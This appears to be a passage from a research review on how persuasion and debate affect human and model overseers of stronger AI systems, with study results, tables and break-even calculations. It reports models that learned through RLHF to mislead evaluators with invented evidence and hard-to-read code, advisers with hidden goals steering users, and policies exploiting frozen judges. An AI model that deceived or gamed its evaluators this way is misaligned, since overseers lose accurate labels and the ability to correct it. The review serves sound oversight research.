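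Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before any person read them. Six language models judged each debate, and the researchers regenerated it until at least one model had switched its verdict toward the side with the technique and none had switched away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of rhetoric that had already swayed a model, and ordinary wordiness or jargon might have less effect. But this screening selected for persuasion less strongly than reinforcement learning would. The researchers also told the models writing the debates which techniques to use, so the experiment doesn't show that training would produce them.

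### A shift toward one side is not a loss of accuracy

Participants were about 51% accurate both in the plain debates and in the debates with a technique. The techniques helped the truthful side as often as they hurt it, so the effects canceled out. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that accuracy was around 60% when the truthful side used a technique and around 43% when the other side did.

If one side uses such a technique in every debate, and $q$ is the share of debates in which that side is the false one, the average effect on accuracy is roughly

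$$\text{change in accuracy} = 8.6 \times (1 - 2q) \text{ percentage points}$$

If the false side is the one using the technique in half of the debates ($q = 1/2$), accuracy doesn't change. If it is the one using the technique in three quarters of them, accuracy falls by 4.3 points, and if it always is, by 8.6. Sensitivity to rhetoric therefore makes an oversight method's labels worse only when rhetoric is more common on the false side. It seems plausible that rhetoric is more common there, since a debater with weak evidence needs it more, but we can't tell from this experiment because it assigned the techniques evenly.

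The judges also had little accuracy to lose, since they scored 51% on a question with two options, about what guessing would give. Accuracy varied widely between stories. Among participants who explained their verdicts, it ranged from 72% on the easiest story to 29% on the hardest, where most people blamed the innocent suspect.

Judges were 63% accurate when the truthful side spoke first and only 41% accurate when it spoke second, a bigger gap than any of the techniques produced. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the order was the same in every version of a story, and the truthful side spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest, so some or all of the gap may be due to differences between the stories.

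After giving their verdicts, 30% of participants in debates where one side used a rhetorical technique correctly named that side. They had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else, but they were no better at finding the culprit, with 52% accuracy against 51%. Because the question came after the verdict, people who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Nearly half of those who read a debate without a technique also reported noticing some bias.

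### Wrong judges were often sure of themselves

Discarding labels that the overseer was unsure about limits the damage only if misled judges tend to be unsure. Michael and colleagues found that judges who claimed to be 90% to 100% certain were overconfident in all four settings. Even in human debates, the setting with the best results, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time. At lower levels of confidence, judges of human debates were too cautious, while judges of human consultancies were still overconfident.

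Judges in human consultancies were right 74% of the time, but their average score, leaving aside a penalty for length, was no better than if they had said 50% every time. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability she gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time she continued the session. Saying 50% and stopping at once scores −1. A judge who is 90% sure scores about −0.15 if she is right and −3.3 if she is wrong, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct answers. The average score in human consultancies was −1.24, and the penalty for length accounts for about 0.2 of that, which leaves a score close to −1.

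The other experiments found broadly similar results, with one partial exception. In the two-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, judges with only a weak incentive to abstain were more often confidently wrong when they had read arguments. In the detective debates, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Confidence was more informative in the study by Carro and colleagues, where judges were right 61% of the time after a debate, and 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Keeping only those high-confidence judgments would have improved the labels but discarded about 72% of them, and a quarter of the rest would still have been wrong.

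A labeler's confidence also affects what the student learns. If people gave their labels as probabilities, as Burns and colleagues' small models did, a confident wrong label would move the student's predictions further from the correct answer than a hesitant wrong label would.

### What these designs share and lack

All of these experiments used short sessions. In the studies by Parrish and colleagues and Recchia and colleagues, judges typically spent between about one minute and several minutes on a question. Participants in the detective study read a single debate. Michael and colleagues' participants took part over several months, but they couldn't see who the human experts were until a session was over, so no expert could build trust with a particular judge. The experiments therefore measure changes in belief about one item and reveal very little about the slower changes in trust and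 standards that might affect someone who works with the same model every day.

Most of the judges were paid non-experts recruited online. The debate students at New York University were more practiced at spotting bad arguments, but they were no better informed about the stories. Specialists judging claims in their own field might be harder to mislead, because they would notice what an expert had left out. In the detective study, though, people who said they knew detective stories well were somewhat less accurate than those who didn't.

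Some features of the designs probably exaggerate the danger. Few real assistants would defend a wrong answer half the time. Others probably understate it. Michael and colleagues' judges learned the correct answer after every session and met regularly to discuss how they had been fooled, which nobody could arrange for questions that humans can't answer. The persuaders were people or models following instructions, not models that had trained on the approval of the judges they faced. (Other researchers have tested evaluators against models trained in that way.)

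None of these studies trained a student on the resulting labels, so their error rates can't be converted into a PGR. A student would probably copy the judges' preference for longer arguments more easily than a mistake that depended on one missing invoice in one story.

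## How well AI systems persuade people, and whether this carries over to evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's wrong answers more convincing to paid evaluators, even though nobody asks the model to defend them. They trained two small language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, and compared how well people could judge the models' work before and after the training. Most persuasion experiments are larger, but they use models told to persuade and members of the public who aren't labeling anything, so applying their results to overseers requires further argument.

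### Evaluators before and after feedback training

One of the two models answered two-option questions about long passages and wrote an argument for each answer. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Live human feedback would have cost too much, so Wen and colleagues trained the models with automatic substitutes. For question answering, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one on the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses.

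A program received a reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This rule resembled how evaluators checked programs in a pilot, where they wrote only two or three simple tests for each. The rule predicted their verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as one evaluator's verdicts predicted another's (0.63).

The evaluators were 35 freelancers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The freelancers had the passage and three minutes per question, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Wen and colleagues had already screened out people who were careless or agreed blindly with the model. The evaluators didn't know whether the work came from before or after the training.

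| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Rise in overall approval (points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The models' own accuracy barely changed. The second row covers only items that both versions of the model got wrong. Evaluators put in at least as much effort after the training. They used the full three minutes on questions either way, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so the increase wasn't due to a few gullible people.

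Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself, for instance by defending one option and then choosing the other. Afterward it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence, including statistics. The programming model's code became harder to read, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluator wrote. In one case, the model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests before training and 26.8% after, but the evaluator found a mistake only in the earlier program.

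The programming errors are not quite persuaded errors, because the programs came with no argument. The students missed bugs in code that was hard to follow. The question-answering errors fit the definition better, but nobody answered those questions without reading the model's argument. The 24-point rise in approval of wrong answers therefore measures what training added to the arguments, and doesn't tell us how many right labels the arguments overturned. An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two options, which does suggest that the arguments misled people. (Part of it may come from the scoring, which treated "unsure" as a rejection and so counted it as an error whenever the model was right.)

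Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models misled evaluators far less often, so the misleading behavior seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model could seldom have known the right answer. The code cut each passage off after roughly 500 tokens, though the average passage had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given any of the passage. Training could therefore reward arguments for being convincing but had almost no way to reward them for being correct.

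When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, reward again rose while accuracy slipped. They then gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer base model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When they removed the full passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The original result may therefore depend on the particular model or prompt.

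This criticism is serious but covers only part of the study. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations, and nobody else seems to have repeated them either. The programming setup had milder versions of the same problem, since the software shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of programs, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large. According to them, Wen and colleagues regard the missing information as a deliberate part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

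In the weak-to-strong situation, the student knows the answer and the supervisor can't check it. Neither version of the experiment quite matches this, because the original training gave the full passage to neither the model nor its reward model, and the corrected training gave it to both. The closest match would pair a model that has read the whole passage with a reward model that has read none of it, which neither team tried. Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a frozen judge comes closer than either version.

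One finding holds up fairly well against the criticism. Text optimized only to score well with a reward model that could not see the passage fooled evaluators more often, even though they had the full passage. Tricks that work on an automatic judge can evidently also fool people, at least when the people are in a hurry.

### A quiz with an unaided comparison group

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, more directly measured the errors that persuasion causes. Participants took a quiz of ten two-option questions and earned money for right answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The partner was instructed to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others, chosen at random. Human partners earned a bonus for persuading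 participants. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3.

| Partner | Accuracy alone | Partner argues for the right answer | Partner argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 (different questions) | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz-takers' accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, so at least 15 of every 100 answers were wrong because of the conversation. This is the clearest count of errors caused by persuasion in any of these studies. With human partners, accuracy fell by about half as much.

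These figures also show how often an adviser can be wrong before it does harm. If Claude had argued for the right answer about 55% of the time, the gains and losses would have canceled out, and accuracy would have stayed at 70%. For DeepSeek the break-even point is about 68%. An honest and capable model should usually do better than that. (The calculation assumes that people wouldn't adjust their trust to the adviser's record.)

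Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human partners wrote 14. It also used more words like "absolutely" and "completely", and an exploratory analysis linked its success more to these words than to length. This is consistent with Carroll and colleagues' suspicion that an authoritative tone was fooling human labelers.

### Persuasion on political questions

The largest experiments measure changes in political opinion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training would have moved people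 by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed.

Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on information and evidence. This prompt moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But only 62% of the claims one version of GPT-4o made with this prompt were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. More likely, accuracy fell because a model that has to make many claims runs out of true ones. An evaluator who tried to check each claim would then have more to check, and more of the claims would be wrong.

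The same experiments included a mild form of training on approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. For open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. For models that developers had already trained extensively, it increased persuasion by an average of only 0.6 points.

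Personal information about the listener mattered even less, increasing the effect by 0.4 points on average and never by more than 1 point. An earlier experiment by Salvi and colleagues found that GPT-4 was more persuasive on political topics when it had demographic information, so the wider evidence is mixed. Still, hiding an overseer's identity from the model would probably do little to protect her.

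The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI was at least as convincing as non-experts and could match experts at writing static text. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with experts in live conversations about UK policy.

| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
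| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. The AI was still more persuasive. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero.

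### A third model that warns the user

Another model might recognize misleading arguments that evaluators miss. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people who each made four decisions with an AI adviser: whom to hire, how much file access to give a coding agent, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the weaker candidate hired. In half the conditions, a second model, the warden, read the conversation and could privately warn the user but couldn't block or edit anything.

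People made the choice that an adviser with a hidden goal was steering them toward 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction ranged from 19 percentage points in hiring, where it wasn't statistically significant, to 45 points in investment. No comparison group decided without an adviser, so the 65.4% includes people who would have chosen badly anyway.

The warden also made people distrust good advice. Honest advisers' success fell by 8.6 points, partly because the warden mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for steering. If every decision counts equally, a warden like this one improves matters overall only when more than about one adviser in five has a hidden goal:

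$$35.0\,a > 8.6\,(1-a) \quad\Rightarrow\quad a > 0.20$$

where $a$ is the share of advisers with a hidden goal. That is probably too harsh on the warden, because some of the lost "success" was harmless. People who refused an honest agent access to a folder often offered it the specific files instead.

Wachowiak and colleagues ran thousands of further conversations with language models in the user's place. In these, a warden no more capable than the simulated user cut the adviser's success from 34.7% to 13.5%, and one as capable as the adviser cut it to 10.8%. The weaker warden did nearly as well, which is encouraging because overseers of a very strong model may have nothing better. But when the researchers compared simulated users with real ones on the same four decisions, no single model predicted people's choices well, and each model's decisions were too uniform. This is a strong reason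 not to use one small model to stand in for a human who reads arguments.

The advisers had only a prompt stating their goal and had never trained against the warden. Training might teach a model to get past the warden as well as the user, much as the policy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment learned to get past its judge.

### Which differences protect evaluators, and which expose them?

An argument changes a label only if it moves the evaluator from one side of the decision to the other, so a 10-point shift in political opinion doesn't mean that 10% of labels would change. The labels most at risk are the ones she was unsure about, and there will be plenty of these when the model knows more than she does. Labels usually concern facts, but this offers little protection, because the quiz questions had right answers too. Evaluators may even be easier to persuade than voters, who have loyalties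 and a reputation to protect. Liu and colleagues point out that their quiz-takers had little to lose by changing their minds, and the same is true of a reviewer who has never seen the code before.

Paying people to be right isn't enough to prevent errors. The quiz-takers and Wen and colleagues' evaluators all had money at stake, but they still made many errors. The payments may have prevented some others, but neither study had an unpaid group for comparison.

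Knowledge probably protects people better. In the comparison with human experts, AI's lead over the experts was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, though this lead is not AI's whole effect. However, the students who checked programs were experienced in Python, and their error rate still rose by 14 points. None of these studies tested specialists without a tight time limit. Such specialists would presumably do better, at least on tasks where they know more than the model.

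A general warning seems to do little. Liu and colleagues told quiz-takers that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", which is roughly what any evaluator already knows about the model she is checking. The warden's warnings may have worked because they were specific and came during the conversation, but nobody has compared the two kinds of warning on people.

More time should help an evaluator who uses it to check the work, but it could hurt one who spends it talking to the model. In the 2025 political experiments, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. An evaluator who only reads a finished answer is therefore safer than one who discusses it. Limiting length and speed also helps, but in the 2026 experiments it only reduced the AI's effect from about 14 points to about 10, which is still as much as the best human debaters achieved.

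Experience with a misleading model protects people only if they can tell that it misled them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants advice on five difficult reasoning questions. The first four conversations established the adviser's record, and the researchers measured how often the adviser persuaded people in the fifth.

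| Adviser's record | Participants learned the right answer each time | Participants never learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an AI with a perfect record persuaded people no more than one with a terrible record. Jones and colleagues also found that people relied heavily on the AI from the start and became more cautious only when they saw it make mistakes. So an overseer may trust an AI too much from the beginning, unlike the reviewer in the earlier example, who gradually checks less over weeks of good work.

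The quiz results are more hopeful, but they may not carry over to overseers. People followed Claude's misleading advice less as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 points per question, while their willingness to follow its good advice hardly changed. These results probably differ from Jones and colleagues' because the quiz-takers could answer 70% of the questions by themselves, so they sometimes knew that Claude was wrong. People working alone on Jones and colleagues' questions were right only 47% of the time. An overseer of a much more capable model would be closer to their position, and nobody could give her the correct answers afterward.

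Persuasion fades over time. A month after talking to GPT-4o about politics, people retained between 36% and 42% of the original change in opinion. But an evaluator gives her label within minutes, while the argument has its full effect, and the label stays in the training data after she has changed her mind.

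## The objection that openness to argument also makes overseers more accurate

A model can talk an overseer who is open to argument out of wrong labels as well as right ones. The weak supervisor in a standard weak-to-strong experiment can't be persuaded either way. If real overseers gain more from good arguments than they lose from bad ones, their labels will be more accurate than these experiments assume, and the published results will be too pessimistic.

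Someone who raises this objection can accept that persuasion leads people into many errors and still doubt that arguments cause more errors than they correct. Whether they do depends largely on how often the model argues for the right answer.

### How often the model has to be right

Suppose an overseer labels a fraction $a$ of items correctly by herself, a fraction $h$ after reading an honest argument, and a fraction $d$ after reading a dishonest one. ("Honest" here means only that the argument supports the right answer. A sincere argument for a wrong answer counts as dishonest, because it has the same effect on the label.) If a share $p$ of the arguments are honest, her accuracy is $ph + (1-p)d$. Listening therefore pays when

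$$p > \frac{a-d}{h-d}$$

With $a = 0.70$, $h = 0.90$ and $d = 0.45$, the break-even share is about 56%. The same rule gives the earlier figures of 55% and 68% for quiz-takers who talked to Claude and DeepSeek.

A model that argued for the right answer 90% of the time would easily exceed this threshold, raising the overseer's accuracy from 70% to 85.5%. With a strong ceiling of 90% and a PGR of 0.5, the student would then reach about 88%, rather than the 80% predicted from an experiment with an unaided supervisor.

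That prediction is a little optimistic, because her remaining errors would be harder for the student to correct. Out of 100 items, she would get 30 wrong by herself. If her mistakes are unrelated to the model's, only 3 of them fall on the 10 items the model gets wrong. After listening to the model, she makes 14.5 errors, 5.5 of which repeat the model's. Her errors fall by about half, but the share that a student similar to the model would already make rises from a tenth to more than a third.

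*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* provides the data to calculate all three quantities for real people. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical, judged whether claims about the disease were true. In each of 448 sessions, a participant answered, questioned a GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The consultant argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

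| Judges | First answer ($a$) | Consultant argued for the right answer ($h$) | Consultant argued for the wrong answer ($d$) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61.4% | 83.9% | 37.4% | 52% |
| Mainstream | 63.4% | 86.1% | 28.6% | 61% |
| Skeptical | 59.3% | 81.8% | 46.8% | 36% |

The judges began with the right answer in 140 of the sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong one, and they gave it up in 71. They began with the wrong answer in 83 of the sessions where the consultant argued for the right one, and changed to it in 62. The consultant therefore overturned half of the right answers it argued against and three quarters of the wrong ones. (Some of this was ordinary wavering. In 14 of 135 sessions, judges abandoned a right answer that the consultant had supported.)

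These figures support the objection, because few useful assistants would argue for the wrong answer half the time. But the break-even share would rise if training on human approval made a model better at defending wrong answers, because $d$ would fall. In the first example, a drop in $d$ from 0.45 to 0.30 would raise the break-even share from 56% to 67%. The honest share could fall at the same time, since approval training may also reward the model for defending answers it has grounds to doubt.

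### More persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

An opponent might prevent this, because better arguers on both sides could help the truth more than they help falsehood. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same kind of story questions as Michael and colleagues. Again, the judges could not see the story, and software marked which quotations were real, but here all the debaters and consultants were language models.

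| Judge's accuracy | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

People who can read the story get about 89% of such questions right, so the human debate judges did nearly as well without it. The judges were also somewhat underconfident. In debates where the judge only read the transcript, discarding judgments below 75% confidence kept 65% of the questions and raised accuracy to 94%. Khan and colleagues had narrowed 30 recruits to 21 judges, but they selected people for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well, without using the correct answers.

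To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers generated up to 32 versions of each argument and had a language model choose the most convincing. That model had not seen the story either, so it could choose only by how convincing an argument would seem to a judge. The selection helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer, and model judges became more accurate. But it helped consultants more when they were defending the wrong answer, and judges became less accurate.

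Khan and colleagues suggest that feedback training had already made the models good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones, so they had more room to improve at defending wrong ones. That would explain the results with consultants, and in the debates the presence of an opponent evidently offset this effect. In terms of the break-even rule, selecting consultants for persuasiveness lowered $d$ by more than it raised $h$.

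This counts against the argument that persuasion makes weak-to-strong results too optimistic. Optimizing for a judge's approval should produce errors through persuasion, but in debate it led to fewer errors overall. However, picking the best of 32 arguments is much weaker optimization pressure than reinforcement learning. As described earlier, models under reinforcement learning kept searching for ways to exploit a frozen judge even with a critic present.

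It is also unclear how much the arguments helped. Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge was considerably more accurate when it read only the debaters' quotations than when it also read their arguments. It was least accurate with arguments and no quotations, because a debater defending the wrong answer could make things up. Quotations also helped Parrish and colleagues' human judges, but adding arguments reversed part of the gain. Both results suggest that an overseer benefits mainly from being open to evidence she can trust, and that the accompanying arguments reduce the benefit. An overseer of a very capable model will often have no software to check which evidence is real.

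These judges also knew nothing about the stories, so a wrong argument could only overturn a guess. Supporting the objection requires evidence about people who already have an opinion, right or wrong.

### Did debate help people, or did they just start low?

Carro and colleagues recorded people's opinions before and after they read a debate about a little-known technology, such as mirror molecules or exascale computing. In the simplest version, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy produced no significant change.

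The debate group's gain looks larger than it was because the group started low. Judges who were confused by the debate and guessed would be right half the time, so confusion alone could have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the 16-point gain. The final accuracy isn't clearly better than guessing either, since 53 of 92 people were right.

These judges, though, gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, which one would not expect from coin-flippers. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 abandoned it, compared with 4 of the 38 who began with the right one. In consultancy, people gave up right and wrong answers at similar rates (18 of 41 and 16 of 39), as one would expect if the arguments carried no information about the truth.

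Two other groups in the same study help settle the question. Both started near 50%. They also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other people or with language models.

| What the judges did after the debate | People | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Discussed it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Discussed it with two language models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
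| All three groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

(The "after" column gives their answers before any discussion.) Across the three groups, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, an imbalance that would very rarely occur by chance. The combined gain is about 10 points, a fairer estimate than 16. The judges of claims about COVID-19 also improved from a start well above chance, going from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. The benefit to people seems real but modest, and much smaller than the 28 points that Khan and colleagues found when debaters could quote from a hidden story.

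In the first debate group, most people who had started with a mistaken general belief about the technology still chose the false statement after the debate, though their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100 without making them more accurate, while average confidence in the first debate group rose from 58 to 68.

These results support the objection for overseers who hear both sides. They support it less for ordinary RLHF, where a person usually reads a model's answers with no opponent to challenge them. In that setting, whether openness to argument makes overseers more accurate depends on the honest share, as in the break-even rule.

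### Model judges gained less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. Without being told to hold any particular belief, the models were already quite accurate, presumably because the facts were in their training data.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
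| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because a judge that starts at 92% accuracy can gain at most 8 points but can lose many more. Five of these six models also ended up far more accurate than the human judges. On questions like these, a developer who only wanted accurate labels would do better to ask one of the stronger models directly than to show people a debate.

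To give the models room to improve, Carro and colleagues also instructed some of them to hold a mistaken general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debate, whereas people with such beliefs had improved by 24 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if the debate gave it strong reasons. A model that didn't change its view may have been following the first instruction.

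An earlier and broader study found similarly mixed results without planting any beliefs. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before judges of varying strength on nine kinds of question. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate usually helped, though judges did better still if they read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, debate beat consultancy but barely beat letting the judge answer alone. Debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro and hurt Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. It also hurt Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged debates between copies of itself.

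The 2024 study also looked at consultants that argued for whichever answer they believed. These consultants were right on 84% of the questions with no hidden article, and the judges found them about equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. Suppose such a judge accepts 90% of what it hears. Then $h$ is 0.90 and $d$ is 0.10, and a judge that is 70% accurate alone becomes more accurate by listening if the honest share is above 75%. Listening to a consultant that is right 84% of the time would therefore improve the judge's labels. But the labels would still contain 90% of the consultant's mistakes, so a student that resembled the consultant would learn little from them. Adding an opponent made the judges much better at noticing a wrong choice, but also slightly more doubtful of right ones.

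### When a critic helps a model judge

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for why debate helps some model judges and not others. In their experiments on coding and logic problems, described earlier, the stronger model also acts as the critic and is free to agree or disagree with the proposed answer. They find that two conditions have to hold:

- The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Otherwise it has nothing useful to add.
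- The judge must treat what the critic says as a claim to check. A judge that treats it as testimony will only summarize it.

To test the second condition, they read samples of the judges' written reasoning and noted how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem itself. They scored verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving every answer.

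| Debater and judge | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic | Change in score with critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 100% | 100% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 88% | 91% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 99% | 98% | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 82% | 31% | +1.4 (not significant) |
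| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 67% | 53% | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers, and the judge checked less once it had a critic to read. The small gpt-oss judge worked through most problems without a critic, but fewer than a third with one. A person who stops reading the code because someone else has reviewed it makes much the same mistake. The reviewer in the earlier example, whose trust grows over a week of good explanations, would also end up checking less.

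This hypothesis is promising, but it rests on only five pairs. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in the other two, so the data can't show whether either condition is enough alone. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same research, adds results on mathematics and describes a minimum capability that a judge needs. Judges below that level tended to summarize the arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did try to check.

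Replies to the critic made no difference in these experiments, and a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. But in Kenton and colleagues' training experiments, the solver's reply helped when the judge was too weak to solve the problems alone, and the student's accuracy improved along with the judge's verdicts. The reply did not help their ordinary judge. Replies may matter only for a judge that depends on the debaters for most of its reasoning, or only once the debaters have learned to exploit it.

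The first condition creates a problem for weak-to-strong training. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's. If the critic is a copy of the student, the labels will largely repeat judgments the student could have made itself. The student may still learn something, because models were better at checking answers than at producing them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the problems correctly classified 76% to 91% of proposed answers, although guessing would classify about half correctly if right and wrong answers were equally common. Training on such labels could turn skill at checking into skill at solving, but it would not teach the student anything that only the overseer knows.

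### Putting debate inside weak-to-strong training

None of these experiments trained a student on the judge's labels, except for the runs in which a solver trained against a frozen judge. A few weak-to-strong experiments have combined such training with debate or other help from the strong model. They are the most direct tests of the objection, although a model supplied the labels in all of them.

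In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model label answers to science questions as correct or incorrect, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those labels. Before this training, the larger model also helped with the labeling. In one version it argued both sides of each answer over three rounds, and in another it supplied background information on the question.

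| Help for the weak supervisor | Weak supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 82.6% |
| Debate, first round | 64.2% | 81.9% |
| Debate, second round | 66.2% | 82.2% |
| Debate, third round | 66.7% | 82.2% |
| Background information | 74.9% | 84.8% |

Debate made the labels worse, and one published failure is a clear example of a model being persuaded into an error. The question was what organic chemistry is the chemistry of, and the proposed answer was hydrogen. On its own, the small model rejected this answer and explained that the field concerns compounds of carbon. It accepted the answer after reading one debater point out that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms and another explain that organic compounds contain carbon.

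Sang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the debate being too long and complex for a model of that size, and note that the debaters had not been trained to follow instructions. They also suggest that debate may work poorly on questions with definite answers. But debate has succeeded on story questions and logic puzzles, which have such answers, so the weakness of the models is the more likely cause.

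When the first round of debate lowered the weak supervisor's score by 3.4 points, the student's score fell by only 0.7, which is within the noise for a test of about 2,000 items. This is weak evidence that students can avoid reproducing some of the errors that arguments cause. It may not apply to errors that follow a consistent pattern, because a small model confused by a long prompt may make fairly scattered mistakes. Background information helped both models, even though it came from the same source as the arguments, so a supervisor can evidently benefit from a stronger model's knowledge without having to judge between opposing arguments.

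*Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* reported better results from debate a year later. The most important difference may be that its weak model trained on correctly labeled questions with the debates in view, whereas Sang and colleagues' supervisor read debates without practice. The trained model could therefore learn which kinds of argument tend to go with right answers and which to discount. Human judges who find out the correct answer after each session get similar practice. But an overseer can only practice on questions that somebody can already answer, and a model might argue differently on questions that nobody can.

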